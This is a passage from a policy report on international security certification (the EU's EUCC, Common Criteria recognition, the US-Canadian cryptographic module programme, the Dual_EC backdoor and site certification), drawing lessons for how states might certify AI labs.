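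One safeguard is the peer assessment, in which at least two experts from different member states inspect a certification body that issues "high" certificates. They normally visit the body in person. For a technical domain, they must also visit the laboratories and question evaluators about specific attacks, a check that was optional in a SOG-IS admission. The experts' report goes to the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, made up of representatives of the national authorities. The group can set a deadline for correcting faults and issue a negative opinion if the body misses it. ENISA then publishes the opinion and the report without their sensitive parts. A buyer could therefore learn what the experts criticised, which is impossible under the CCRA.

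However, even after a negative opinion, only the national authority can cancel the body's authorisation, and it may be reluctant to do so when the body is from its own country or even one of its own departments. The Act tries to limit this conflict of interest by requiring authorities to separate certification from supervision. Other authorities and the Commission review this separation at least once every five years.

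The experts also need to examine only two products at the "high" level, chosen from a list that the certification body provides. As with the CCRA's assessments, checking two files is unlikely to expose a body that only sometimes lets weak work through. At the "substantial" level, the regulation requires no peer assessment of the certification body, so a private company could issue certificates that 27 governments must recognise even if no foreign expert has looked at its work.

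Annual sampling fills part of this gap. Each national authority must check at least 4% of EUCC certificates a year, chosen according to risk. In a country with 500 valid certificates, that means at least 20 checks. If a tenth of the certificates were defective, 20 random checks that always recognised a defect would have about a 12% chance of missing the problem in one year, compared with 81% for the two products checked in a peer assessment. Choosing certificates by risk should reduce that chance further.

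The authority can ask the body that issued the certificate to review it, but the laboratory that did the original evaluation normally reassesses the product. This is a weakness, because a laboratory that missed a flaw for lack of the right skills may well miss it again. The authority can open its own investigation only if it has sufficient reason to believe that the product no longer complies.

### Vulnerabilities after certification

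BSI already required genua to report vulnerabilities in its certified firewall. The EUCC makes similar duties common to all member states. A developer that learns of a possible flaw must record it and work out whether an attacker could exploit it, using the same attack ratings as in the evaluation. What follows depends on the result:

- If the flaw probably affects the product's conformity with its certificate, the developer must send an analysis to the certification body or the national authority.
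- If the developer can fix the flaw, it proposes a remedy, and the certification body reviews the certificate.
- If nobody can fix it, the certification body must withdraw the certificate, unless exploiting the flaw would take a stronger attacker than the certificate covers.

These rules set no fixed deadline for analysing a flaw, but the time taken must suit the flaw's severity. For other breaches, such as selling a product that differs from the certified one, the developer has at most 30 days to respond. The certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, or up to a year with the authority's approval, and the developer must tell its customers the reason for the suspension.

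The EUCC also reduces the conflict between keeping a product certified and keeping it patched. A fix for an exploitable vulnerability counts as a major change, so the product normally needs a new evaluation before it can get a new certificate. But a developer can have its patching process evaluated along with the product. If the developer then finds a critical vulnerability, it can release the patch immediately and must send it to the laboratory within five working days.

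National authorities share information about flaws with each other and with ENISA, but the certification body must leave out how to exploit them. This rule reduces the risk that one country's intelligence service will use another country's reports for attacks, but it does not remove the conflict of interest within a country, because the developer's own analysis may contain those details. An early version of ENISA's certificate list names CCN, part of Spain's intelligence service, among the responsible authorities.

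### At the EU's border

CCRA members outside the EU recognise EUCC certificates under certain conditions and within their usual limits. Canada and Japan may not recognise a certificate from a private EUCC body at all, because the CCRA's committee decided against allowing several certification bodies in one country.

While European officials were planning the new scheme, ENISA's *Transitioning Existing Certification Schemes to the Emerging EU Certification Framework* (2019) listed the scheme's connection with the CCRA and with countries of the European Economic Area (EEA) among the open issues. Experts from the Norwegian and British certification bodies reviewed the study.

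The Commission has since said that any non-EU state that wants its own certificates recognised throughout the EU must conclude an agreement with the EU as a whole. The state needs an independent public authority with powers to investigate and punish, an independent accreditation body, and procedures for handling vulnerabilities and complaints. For certificates at the "high" assurance level, the agreement must also include a joint check equivalent to peer assessment. This is much more than the CCRA requires, since a state would have to build something close to the EU's own system of supervision.

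The regulation's recitals add that such agreements should replace similar existing ones. Member states may continue their current cooperation with other countries "for a limited period", which the recitals do not define. They do not name the CCRA either, though the description fits it. If the Commission applied this strictly, EU governments would eventually have to stop recognising Japanese or Canadian certificates individually and leave recognition to the EU.

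Norway is not an EU member but belongs to the EEA, and it adopts much EU law once the EEA's members formally agree to include it. In July 2026, *Cybersikkerhetsforordningen*, from the Norwegian legal tracker Europalov, still listed the EUCC regulation's publication in the EU as the latest step, with no sign of adoption in the EEA. Norway therefore appears to depend on the SOG-IS agreement and the CCRA for recognition of its certificates, even though the EU members of SOG-IS have moved to the EUCC.

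Britain has less to lose in the short term because it no longer issues Common Criteria certificates. It can still accept EUCC certificates through the CCRA. It would need a certification body and an agreement with the EU to regain recognition of British certificates throughout the EU.

Companies are in a better position than their governments, since the EUCC is open to developers from anywhere. A British firm can have its product certified in France or the Netherlands.

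### The first 112 certificates and the planned new law

ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* listed 112 certificates in late October 2026, twenty months after the scheme opened. Most of the 50 at the top of the list are for chips, smart cards and the software on them. Seven certification bodies issued these 50, but one issued 28. Such concentration may reflect certification shopping, but experience with smart cards explains it just as well.

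Several of the certified products, including Hikvision's network cameras and ZTE's optical transmission equipment, come from Chinese companies. Earlier in the year, ENISA also listed Huawei routers. All EU governments must recognise these certificates, but they don't have to buy the products.

The Commission wants to deal with suppliers separately. On 20 January 2026 it proposed *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), a law to replace the Cybersecurity Act. According to the European Commission's *EU cybersecurity policies*, the new law would reduce the risks from non-EU suppliers that raise security concerns, strengthen ENISA and expand EU-wide certification.

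EU leaders made the proposal a priority in April (Council of the EU, 2026), but it has not moved fast. Tar and Newman (2026), in *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*, report a provisional timetable in which a European Parliament committee votes in January 2027 and the full Parliament votes in March. The 2019 Act therefore still governs the EUCC as of December 2026.

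### Consumer labels across a wider group of states

The Commission has also joined the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative, a much looser project that includes states far from Europe. Its members issued a joint statement on the security of connected devices on 4 November 2026. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative (GCLI)* lists the other members as Germany, Finland, Hungary, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Brunei and the United Arab Emirates.

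The initiative aims at baseline security for consumer devices, which is much less than the resistance to expert attacks required for a "high" certificate. Its members want to make compliance cheaper for manufacturers and plan a forum for cooperation. They keep their own laws and powers, and the Commission's announcement mentions no duty to accept another member's label.

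## Where recognition stops: classified systems, national procurement and the British withdrawal

The states in the labelling initiative kept their own laws and powers. CCRA members promised each other more, but four articles of the 2014 text allow a member to limit or end its commitment.

| Article | What a member may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with the law, in particular where the product would protect classified information | For classified information, the refusal applies only to that use |
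| 11 | Refuse certificates that are in dispute | The members must first try to settle the matter by negotiation, and the refusing member notifies the others |
| 16 | Leave the arrangement | Written notice to the other members |
| 18 | Break any of its commitments without legal consequences | None, because the CCRA binds nobody in law |

Article 3 probably matters most in daily practice. If Japan certifies a database at EAL2, Canada may refuse the certificate for a system that holds military secrets, but should still accept it for a tax office. The exception predates the 2014 cut. Both the 2000 Common Criteria arrangement and the 1999 European SOG-IS agreement allowed refusal "in respect of that application only".

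The reference to the law makes Article 3 broader than it looks, since members write their own laws. A government that wants to reject foreign certificates for a type of system can adopt a rule against them and then cite it.

The announcements on the Common Criteria Portal from late 2016 to the end of 2025 mention no refusal after a dispute under Article 11. However, a refusing member only has to tell the other members, so the public might never hear of a refusal.

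### The American rule for national security systems

The United States once accepted foreign certificates even for national security systems. Under the policy described in *NSTISSP No. 11, Revised Fact Sheet* (2003), an evaluation under the recognition arrangement was enough to qualify a commercial product for these systems. Only products the government had developed itself needed an evaluation by the NSA or through an NSA-approved process.

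The current rule is narrower. It comes from the Committee on National Security Systems, which reissued its Policy No. 11 on 28 February 2025. Agencies must now choose commercial products for these systems from the Product Compliant List kept by NIAP, the American scheme, according to DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership’s Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), a report by the Pentagon's internal watchdog. The list names the country that certified each product, so a foreign certificate can still qualify, but it has to meet American conditions:

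- The laboratory must have evaluated the product against a protection profile that NIAP approves.
- The product's claims must match the profile exactly. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, who used to evaluate products at an American laboratory, describes this as "no more and no less" than the profile requires.
- NIST's validation programme must have tested the cryptographic algorithms that the product claims, wherever it has a test for them. Patel describes this as a rule for American evaluations, but it presumably applies to foreign ones too.
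- No law, executive order or directive may bar the product from national security systems.

The genugate firewall would fail the first condition because it does not conform to any profile. The deeper examination behind its EAL4+ certificate would not help genua get it onto the list. Genua also could not rely on the argument that no suitable profile exists, because in that case NIST's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in Cloudaware's *SA-4(7) Acquisition Process*, requires validated cryptography rather than an ordinary Common Criteria certificate.

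Strictly speaking, the United States doesn't refuse the German certificate in this case, because it would also exclude an American firewall without an approved profile. The CCRA commits members to giving foreign certificates the same weight as their own, so a government whose purchasing rules give no weight to either has met that commitment.

Products used to protect classified information need more than a place on NIAP's list. The 2013 version of the policy, quoted by NSA (2023), gave preference to solutions that layer two or more evaluated commercial products. The NSA keeps a separate list of products for such solutions, the *CSfC Components List*. Before adding a product, the NSA considers the vendor's record of fixing flaws, its supply chain and any foreign ownership or influence. The vendor must sign an agreement to fix vulnerabilities promptly, and some functions that are optional in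 the ordinary evaluation become compulsory.

Products evaluated abroad have passed even this test. In December 2020 the NSA's *Components List* included several Aruba network controllers evaluated at CSC Australia. The current list includes a Juniper firewall and a Northrop Grumman program for encrypted connections, both evaluated at Teron Labs, another Australian laboratory. These were easy cases for the NSA, since all three vendors are American and Australia is a long-standing intelligence partner. But they show that an American company can have its product evaluated in Australia and then sell it for use with classified US information.

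National control did not always make the list reliable. On 23 February 2024 NIAP certified two products from Ivanti, an American company whose software lets staff connect to an office network remotely. Attackers were already exploiting flaws in both, and the NSA had issued an emergency directive about them in January. NIAP's staff had access to the NSA's directives, but no rule required them to check for one. Ivanti had also chosen a profile for general network devices, so the laboratory never tested one product's main function, the encrypted remote connection. The DoD Office of Inspector General told NIAP about the flaws and the directive in May 2024, and more than fourteen months later both products were still on the list.

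NIAP has since removed the versions it certified in 2024 and changed several rules. Vendors must now choose a profile that covers a product's core function, and NIAP can withdraw a certificate when a directive bans the product. But the American government had the control it needed over these two products and didn't use it for more than a year.

### Germany's approval for classified use

Germany's BSI, which certified genugate, has a separate procedure for products that protect German state secrets. The federal regulation on classified information lists eleven security functions, and a product that performs one of them to protect such information needs BSI's approval. BSI official Dirk Jung compares this approval with Common Criteria certification in cryptovision's slides *Anpassung der VSA und ihre Auswirkung auf den Einsatz zugelassener IT-Sicherheitsprodukte* (2023).

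| | Approval for classified use | Common Criteria certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Protecting state secrets | Comparable results under international criteria |
| Who applies | A public authority that needs the product | The manufacturer |
| Who decides what to examine | BSI | The manufacturer |
| Who examines it | BSI, sometimes with laboratories | An evaluation laboratory |
| Sale of the product | Restricted, depending on the classification | Unrestricted |
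| International standing | NATO or the EU may also approve it | Recognition under the CCRA and SOG-IS |

The approval procedure removes two weaknesses of ordinary certification, because the developer neither sets the scope of the examination nor hires the examiner. BSI still bases its document requirements on the Common Criteria, asking for a security target, design documents, source code, test evidence and a vulnerability analysis. A company that has been through an EAL4 evaluation will therefore have much of the paperwork ready, but it still needs BSI's own approval.

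An approval usually lasts three years and covers one exact version of a product, up to a stated level of secrecy. If no approved product is available in time, BSI can issue a temporary permit, usually for six to twelve months. BSI tells the authority about the weaknesses it knows of, and the authority must accept the remaining risk and plan a replacement. Some approved systems stay under control after delivery, and a private company that wants to use one must promise BSI not to take it abroad without BSI's agreement.

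BSI therefore does not accept even its own Common Criteria certificate as sufficient for classified use, so when Germany declines to rely on a French or Japanese certificate for this purpose, it does not necessarily distrust France or Japan.

Secrets that several countries share are harder to handle, because one country's approval puts the others at risk. Jung's slides show that BSI's approval of an encryption product can cover NATO information at the two lowest classification levels, and EU information at those levels within German networks. At the "secret" level, the product needs a second evaluation, by a NATO agency for NATO information or by a qualified authority from another member state for EU information. The Council of the European Union also keeps its own register, the *List of approved cryptographic products (LACP) for protecting EU Classified Information (EUCI)* (2014).

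Close allies thus recognise each other's certificates for ordinary products but repeat the examination for their most sensitive shared information. States certifying AI labs could likewise have a second country repeat only the most important tests. This would cost more than recognition but much less than two full examinations.

### Why Britain stopped issuing certificates

On 1 October 2019 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that had taken over the British scheme, stopped issuing certificates. On its Common Criteria page, the NCSC argues that good security also depends on how developers build products, how organisations design and monitor their systems, and how quickly they respond to threats. It says that evaluating individual products "can play a part", but it thought that part was shrinking. It saw limited demand from British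 buyers and developers, and concluded that running a national scheme was no longer an appropriate use of its resources.

Britain kept most of what it had as a member. It still recognises other countries' certificates, and it promised to keep working on collaborative profiles for technologies that interest it and on the underlying ISO standards. It gave up supervising evaluations and the ability to have British certificates recognised abroad.

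Recognition itself may have reduced demand for British certification. A British developer could get a certificate in Germany or the Netherlands that British buyers would accept, so closing the national scheme did little harm to developers or buyers. Every other issuing country could close its scheme for the same reason, but half of the CCRA's members already issue no certificates, and the arrangement needs some countries to keep paying for certification bodies.

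The NCSC did not mention Britain's departure from the EU, and the government's plans at the time suggest it was not a reason for the decision, even though the EU had just passed the law that would replace SOG-IS. The UK government's *EU Cyber Security Certification (EU Exit) Call for Views*, which closed two weeks after the NCSC's decision, proposed to negotiate mutual recognition with future EU schemes. Each scheme would have to improve British security, meet a consumer need, benefit British business and be open and transparent. The government was therefore still interested in having British certificates accepted in the EU while the NCSC, its technical agency, was closing the scheme that issued them.

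The NCSC's later work suggests that its criticism of product certification was sincere. It adopted principles-based assurance, which Duncan A's *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* traces to a 2021 white paper. Helen L, who led the NCSC's technical assurance group, said that checklists work best for products in a static environment where threats change little. UKAuthority's *NCSC points to principles based assurance for technology* quotes her conclusion that a checklist-based approach "only goes so far". Krummeck had made a similar complaint about the 2014 reform, but he wanted better evaluations by experienced people, whereas the NCSC gave up certificates.

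The NCSC's new resilience tests set no minimum standard and don't lead to a certificate. According to BSI Group, a British standards company unrelated to the German agency, the NCSC chose this so that buyers would not rely on a certificate that might not suit their own risks. A transport company may care most about keeping its services running, for example, while a school may care more about confidential data. This is a reasonable response to buyers who read only "EAL4+" on a brochure, but it leaves other governments with no certificate to recognise. For *Characterising assurance*, Spencer (2022) interviewed practitioners while the old schemes were closing and found that they accepted the need for change but were unsure what would come next.

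### New Zealand's change of status

New Zealand gave up its issuing status in October 2021, but the Common Criteria Portal did not announce this until November 2022. New Zealand had run a joint certification authority with Australia and wanted its status to reflect how much it contributed. The programme continued and changed its name from "Australasian" to "Australian".

Britain closed its own scheme because it doubted the value of product evaluation. New Zealand didn't criticise evaluation, but left it to a partner whose certificates it could go on accepting. Both countries stayed in the CCRA, though they could have withdrawn by sending a letter. Accepting certificates takes little effort, so their staying doesn't show how much they use them. Britain's promise about foreign certificates has also become vaguer, since it no longer has its own to compare them with. It now says that they provide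 "a level of confidence" in a product.

### Did members ever rely on certificates for their secrets?

Members' ability to decline some certificates may be the reason recognition works at all. Most of the agencies that founded the CCRA were responsible for protecting state secrets, and they could hardly have signed if another country's mistake might have forced an unsafe product onto a military network. This explanation fits the exception for classified information, which was in both agreements from the start, and the lack of any public case of a member leaving over a certificate it did not want to accept.

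American policy has allowed foreign certificates to count even where much was at stake. In 2003 a certificate from any issuing member could qualify a product for a national security system, and the NSA's list for classified solutions still includes products that Australians evaluated. Germany's rules better support the view that members accepted certificates only where little was at stake, since BSI makes a separate decision on products for classified use. Policies and product lists don't show how much weight officials gave to the foreign work, but it is an exaggeration to say that members never relied on it.

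The German and American rules also apply to domestic certificates, although both explanations treat the exits as a defence against other countries. An ordinary evaluation does not examine who owns the vendor, and the vendor may have chosen what the laboratory looked at. A government protecting secrets therefore has reason to require further checks, even if it fully trusts the foreign laboratory.

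On balance, letting states opt out seems to have made recognition workable for products such as firewalls. The same firewall can protect a tax office and an army, so an agreement that excludes the army still spares the developer many repeated evaluations. An AI lab is different because the same model weights are at risk whoever uses the model. If states could refuse certificates wherever the stakes were highest, they might refuse them for the labs that most needed certifying.

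## The joint US-Canadian validation of cryptographic modules

The United States and Canada have jointly run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) since July 1995. CCRA members keep separate national schemes, but the CMVP has a single set of rules, laboratories and certificates for both countries. Because they issue the certificates together, neither country has to decide whether to accept the other's.

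The American partner is NIST, the civilian standards institute. The Canadian partner is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which belongs to the Communications Security Establishment, the signals intelligence agency that signed the CCRA for Canada. Before the programme existed, each government office had to assess encryption products itself, without standard requirements, and vendors had to support each assessment, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025).

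### What the programme validates

A cryptographic module is the hardware, software or firmware that encrypts data, creates keys or signs messages. It can be a whole product, such as an encrypted drive, or part of one, such as a library inside an operating system. The vendor defines the module's boundary, and the certificate covers only what lies inside it. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University stresses that the certificate does not cover the application or the system around the module.

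The requirements come from FIPS 140, an American federal standard with four levels. Unlike EALs, these levels set how well a module must protect itself.

| Level | Main protection required |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms that work correctly, with no special physical protection |
| 2 | Visible traces if someone opens the module, and separate roles for users and administrators |
| 3 | Detection of tampering, with deletion of the keys, and a check of each user's identity |
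| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any side, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

The laboratory rates the module in 11 areas, and the lowest rating becomes the overall level. A module can therefore be stronger than its overall level in an area that matters to a particular buyer. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns purchasers in *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* that the overall level is not necessarily the most important rating.

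American federal agencies must use validated modules to encrypt sensitive unclassified information, and Canada's centre recommends the same to Canadian departments. Both partners treat data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted. Vendors therefore have a much stronger reason to seek validation than they had to seek Common Criteria certificates in Britain, where the NCSC found little demand for them.

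The test standard breaks each requirement into a statement that must be true, the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must take. Krummeck objected to checklists like this for whole products, but they suit cryptography better because an encryption algorithm's output is either right or wrong. The checklists can still miss attacks such as TPM-Fail, in which researchers recovered keys from validated chips by timing the chips' operations.

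### How the two governments divide the work

The National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, which is part of NIST, accredits the laboratories for both countries. A laboratory needs at least two testers who have passed an exam of about a hundred questions, which they must pass again every four years. Assessors, including experts from the CMVP, spend two or three days on site. They also give an applicant laboratory a module to test and judge the laboratory's competence from its report, a step that the CCRA's admission procedure does not include.

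Accredited laboratories must submit at least two reports a year, and they receive penalty points for bad ones. A report on a module with a security flaw can add five points. If a laboratory reaches 12 points within two years, the CMVP recommends its suspension.

The two governments make decisions jointly, under signed agreements that neither appears to have published. Their programme managers decide who reviews each report, so there is no fixed division of work. Reviewers send the laboratory questions until they are satisfied. Each month, both governments sign one certificate for the newly validated modules. NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2025) for November covers 48 modules. The Canadian official signed it on 18 December and the American on 23 January 2026.

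If a flaw turns up later, the partners and the laboratory investigate it, and the two governments decide whether to revoke the validation or add a warning.

US export law limits this cooperation. NIST alone reviews modules that fall under US arms-export rules and signs their certificates, and the public list leaves out these modules' names. More generally, if either country's law prevents product information from leaving its territory, that country validates the product alone.

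Canada also depends on how well the American side functions. NIST charges a fee for each submission, Canada charges none, and no review starts until NIST has confirmed payment. Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, told an OpenSSL conference in October that the US government shutdown had partly disrupted the programme because the staff who handled the fees, unlike the reviewers, were not classed as essential.

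### One module from laboratory to certificate

The Go Cryptographic Module is a software library that provides encryption and signatures for programs written in Go. Its vendor is Geomys, an American company, and Lightship tested it. The daily record in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows how long each later stage took.

| Stage | Start | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a reviewer | 20 May 2025 | 200 |
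| Under review | 6 December 2025 | 116 |
| Laboratory answers the reviewers' comments | 1 April 2026 | 15 |
| Programme checks the answers | 16 April 2026 | 11 |

The partners issued the certificate on 27 April 2026, after 342 days. For most of that time Geomys and Lightship could only wait. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 November update* (2025) reported that fewer than 40 modules were still ahead in the queue. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) quotes the laboratory as saying, more than two months into the review, that it had not yet heard from the reviewers. An Intel module that joined the list in June 2025 took 341 days, according to sec-certs.

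By the time the Go cryptographic module received its certificate, Go 1.26 had already shipped with a newer version, which needed its own validation. NIST's *Certificate #5247* is at Level 1 and lasts until April 2031, but it carries a warning that the programme gives no assurance of the minimum strength of the keys the module generates. The warning is probably there because this version takes its random data from outside the module's boundary.

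The newer version has its own source of randomness, which the programme has made practically compulsory for modules submitted since the start of 2026. This source needs a separate certificate before the laboratory can submit the module, and in September 2025 Geomys learned that the queue for that certificate took up to three months. When NIST's comments finally arrived, it turned out that the laboratory had not asked Geomys for data that a new test might require. Geomys could find no public description of that test.

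Even so, the newer version moved faster. It joined the list on 22 April 2026, waited about 80 days for a reviewer, and left the list in mid-November, probably because the partners had validated it.

Other modules also appear to be moving faster. Lawlor counted 236 modules on the list in September 2025. A year later there were 202, according to sec-certs' *Modules In Process*, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) shows 181 on 30 November. Of the 172 whose names are public, only 13 were waiting for a reviewer. Nine of these had entered that stage since late October, though some may have waited longer because a new submission resets the date. The other four, all SK hynix drives, had dates from 2025. Another 69 were under review, and in 52 cases the laboratory had to answer comments. The longest delays may now come after the review has started.

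### From FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3

Part of the backlog came from a change of standard. The 2001 standard, FIPS 140-2, contained its own requirements. According to NIST, its 2019 successor refers instead to two international standards, ISO/IEC 19790 for the requirements and ISO/IEC 24759 for the tests.

Basing FIPS 140-3 on an ISO standard made it nominally less American, but the CMVP is allowed to change the tests and replace whole annexes of the standard, including the list of approved algorithms. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) calls FIPS 140-3 "basically an empty pointer" to an ISO document that readers have to buy. NIST replaced one annex with its own document, which now refers readers to a web page because the formal documents are so slow to change.

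The programme began to review modules under the new standard in 2022. By February 2024 it had validated only 19, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. It then offered two-year provisional certificates to modules submitted before January 2024. These were based on a less rigorous review, which atsec's *The NCCoE’s Automation of the CMVP* (2024) argues partly defeated the purpose of certification. Lawlor thinks they also didn't shorten the wait much.

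All remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates expired on 22 September 2026. Under the programme's rules, an expired certificate moves to a "historical" list, and a government agency may keep using the module if it has assessed the risk itself. The expiry did not weaken the modules, but vendors lost the advantage of a current certificate, and agencies had to make a judgement the programme had previously made for them.

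NIST hopes to prevent another backlog by automating part of the review. Laboratories would submit evidence in a structured form that software can check, instead of reports that people must read. A test server was running by May 2025, and atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* (2026) announced a NIST presentation in April on putting the system into use. A draft guide was open for comment until June, according to ThreatCluster.

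The project therefore probably came too late to explain much of the shorter queue. Lawlor described a simpler measure, which was to narrow the reviews of some modules, such as Level 1 software. He said the programme had about 15 staff, and it would be surprising if so few people had become so much faster without checking less. Software can find a missing test result, but judging whether the laboratory understood the module will be harder to automate.

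### Other countries as users

Companies from many countries use the programme. The November list includes Samsung from South Korea, Toshiba from Japan, Thales from France, Utimaco from Germany, and Alibaba and Hikvision from China. The standard does not cover a vendor's ownership or supply chain, and Canada's centre leaves those matters to the buyer. ECSEC's *CMVP Testing*, a Japanese page for vendors, calls FIPS 140-3 the de facto standard for cryptographic modules.

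A foreign government can consult the list of certificates and each module's public security policy for free, but it has no vote and no right to see the laboratory's report. A foreign government, competitor or academic that believes a validated module breaks the rules can send the CMVP a signed technical request. The CMVP forwards the request to the laboratory that tested the module and then reviews the laboratory's answer.

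Other countries can also help write the ISO standard, but their influence is limited because the CMVP can override the standard. They are in a weaker position than the CCRA's accepting members, which at least have a vote.

### Dual_EC

Canada has a say in the programme, but that did not protect it from a suspect American algorithm. In 2006 NIST approved four random number generators, including the NSA's Dual_EC. Encryption keys are random numbers, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys.

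Dual_EC uses two public constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. In each round it does the following:

- It outputs most of the *x*-coordinate of *sQ*.
- It takes the *x*-coordinate of *sP* as its next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the constants knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. The output leaves out only 16 bits, so this person can try all 65,536 possibilities to recover the point *sQ*. Multiplying it by *d* gives *dsQ* = *sP*, which contains the next secret number. From then on, the person can predict everything the generator produces.

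Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft demonstrated this possibility in 2007. They could not show that anyone knew *d*, but the NSA had not explained how it chose the points. The standard described a way to generate other points, but the programme required vendors to use the NSA's if they wanted FIPS 140 validation for the generator.

In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had put a back door into the standard. NIST advised against using Dual_EC that month and later removed it. The NSA has never admitted to a back door, although its research director wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop support for the generator was regrettable. Two years after the leak, Juniper discovered that intruders had altered its firewalls, which used Dual_EC with a different value for the constant *Q*. Researchers found that the intruders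 had replaced Juniper's value with their own.

Validation testing was not designed to catch flaws in the algorithm itself, and a perfect implementation of Dual_EC would still have been unsafe. The testing did not reliably catch simpler problems either. The laboratories' tests missed a bug that made Dual_EC unusable in OpenSSL's validated module, which the OpenSSL project disclosed in December 2013.

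According to the same newspaper, the Canadian signals intelligence agency was running the work on the international version of the standard and let the NSA take over the drafting. It may have known what the NSA wanted, in which case the NSA did not abuse its trust. Canadian companies and departments were exposed whether or not it knew. A second government's signature offers little protection if its own intelligence agency is willing to accept the weakness.

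### The elliptic-curve seeds

The NSA also supplied the numbers, called seeds, used to generate widely used elliptic curves in an American standard adopted in 2000. A public formula turns each seed into a curve, so the NSA could not simply choose a curve it liked. But it could have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. The NSA did not explain where the seeds came from, which looked worse after Dual_EC.

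The AI company Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* on 16 October 2026 that one of its internal models had worked out, in under half an hour, where the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from. Human searchers had been following an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. According to Anthropic, they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, which makes a back door much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, who is also the Go module's contact at Geomys, had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier. He reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that he reproduced the result.

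The NSA probably sabotaged one standard and now seems unlikely to have put a back door in the other, but it did not explain the constants in either. A partner can protect itself with fairly little effort by refusing to approve any constant without a public, repeatable account of how its author chose it. Such a rule would have forced the NSA to justify *P* and *Q* before 2006 and prevented more than two decades of suspicion about the curves.

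### Could more states join?

Several conditions made it easier for the United States and Canada to share a programme. They were already close intelligence partners and were content to use the same algorithms for sensitive but unclassified information. The tests have fairly definite answers, and Canada accepted an American standard, an American accreditation body and American fees. It got a vote, access to most laboratory reports and a certificate that its own departments could use, without building the whole system itself.

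A third partner could supply more reviewers, which would help a programme that has about 15. It would probably also want a say over the approved algorithms. Joint decisions are manageable between two governments, but if ten had to agree, each could block a new algorithm or a revocation. Vendors would also have to show confidential reports to more governments, although American law already keeps some of these reports from Canada.

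After more than thirty years, the programme still has only two partners, while the CCRA, whose members have to share less, has grown to 36. A joint programme for AI labs might likewise suit two or three close allies, provided they first agreed on what to test. Other states could use its certificates, but they would have to trust the partners' intelligence agencies as well as their examiners.

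## Certifying the sites where products are developed and made

The agreements and programmes covered so far issue or recognise certificates for products. An AI lab is an organisation that works in particular buildings and on particular networks, so the closest thing in the Common Criteria to certifying an AI lab is site certification. A chip factory or design office can apply for its own certificate, which confirms that an evaluation laboratory has examined how the site protects the designs and products it handles. The site's customers can then rely on that certificate for many different products.

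### What the life-cycle requirements cover

A well-designed chip can still be unsafe if a thief copies its keys at the factory or an employee alters the design before production. The Common Criteria therefore include a class of evaluation tasks, known as ALC, for the product's life cycle.

| Part of ALC | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| ALC_CMC and ALC_CMS | It can identify every version of every design file and component, and it controls changes to them |
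| ALC_DVS | Its physical, procedural, personnel and other measures keep the design secret and unaltered during development and production |
| ALC_DEL | The product reaches the customer without tampering |
| ALC_LCD | It follows a defined sequence of stages from planning to delivery |
| ALC_TAT | Its development tools give consistent and predictable results |
| ALC_FLR | It tracks and corrects flaws and informs users |

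Development security (ALC_DVS) is the part most relevant to an AI lab. It is first required at EAL3, where the developer documents its security measures and the evaluator checks that staff follow them. EAL6 requires a stricter version, ALC_DVS.2, under which the developer must also justify why the measures are sufficient against the attackers the product has to resist.

### Why one chip can involve a dozen sites

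*Site Certification* (2007), a Common Criteria guidance document that BSI edited, describes developers whose work is spread over a dozen or more sites around the world. Producing a smart card can easily require that many sites. ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) divides this production into design, masks (the stencils that transfer the design onto silicon), wafers, wafer testing, assembly, card manufacturing and personalisation (loading the cardholder's data). Different companies may carry out these stages, and each may use several buildings.

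Some of the sites are easy to overlook. BSI's *Amkor Taiwan* (2025) covers three sites that test wafers, and BSI's *Advanced Semiconductor Engineering Inc. Kaohsiung Factory (ASEKH)* lists seven buildings in Taiwan that package and test chips. BSI has also certified a Munich research institute that dismantles chips to find out why they failed. According to BSI's *Fraunhofer EMFT, Institut für Elektronische Mikrosysteme und Festkörper-Technologien* (2024), the institute is not directly involved in developing the products, but an attacker could learn a lot from its work.

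If every product evaluation had to include a visit to every site, evaluators would have to make what the Common Criteria guidance calls "an extensive world tour". For a company that makes ten products at the same twelve sites, separate evaluations would require 120 site examinations. Site certificates would reduce this to 12, plus renewals.

Pressure to get certified can come from a factory's customers. GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, spent between €1 million and €10 million over two years on security and IT systems at its Dresden factory before BSI certified it, according to the trade news site Evertiq. NXP, a Dutch chip company and customer of the factory, was a key driver of the certification.

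### From the site security target to the certificate

The procedure ends with a certification report and a certificate, as for a product. Three steps come before that:

1. **Scope.** The applicant decides what counts as the site. It can be a whole company, one floor of a building or parts of several locations.
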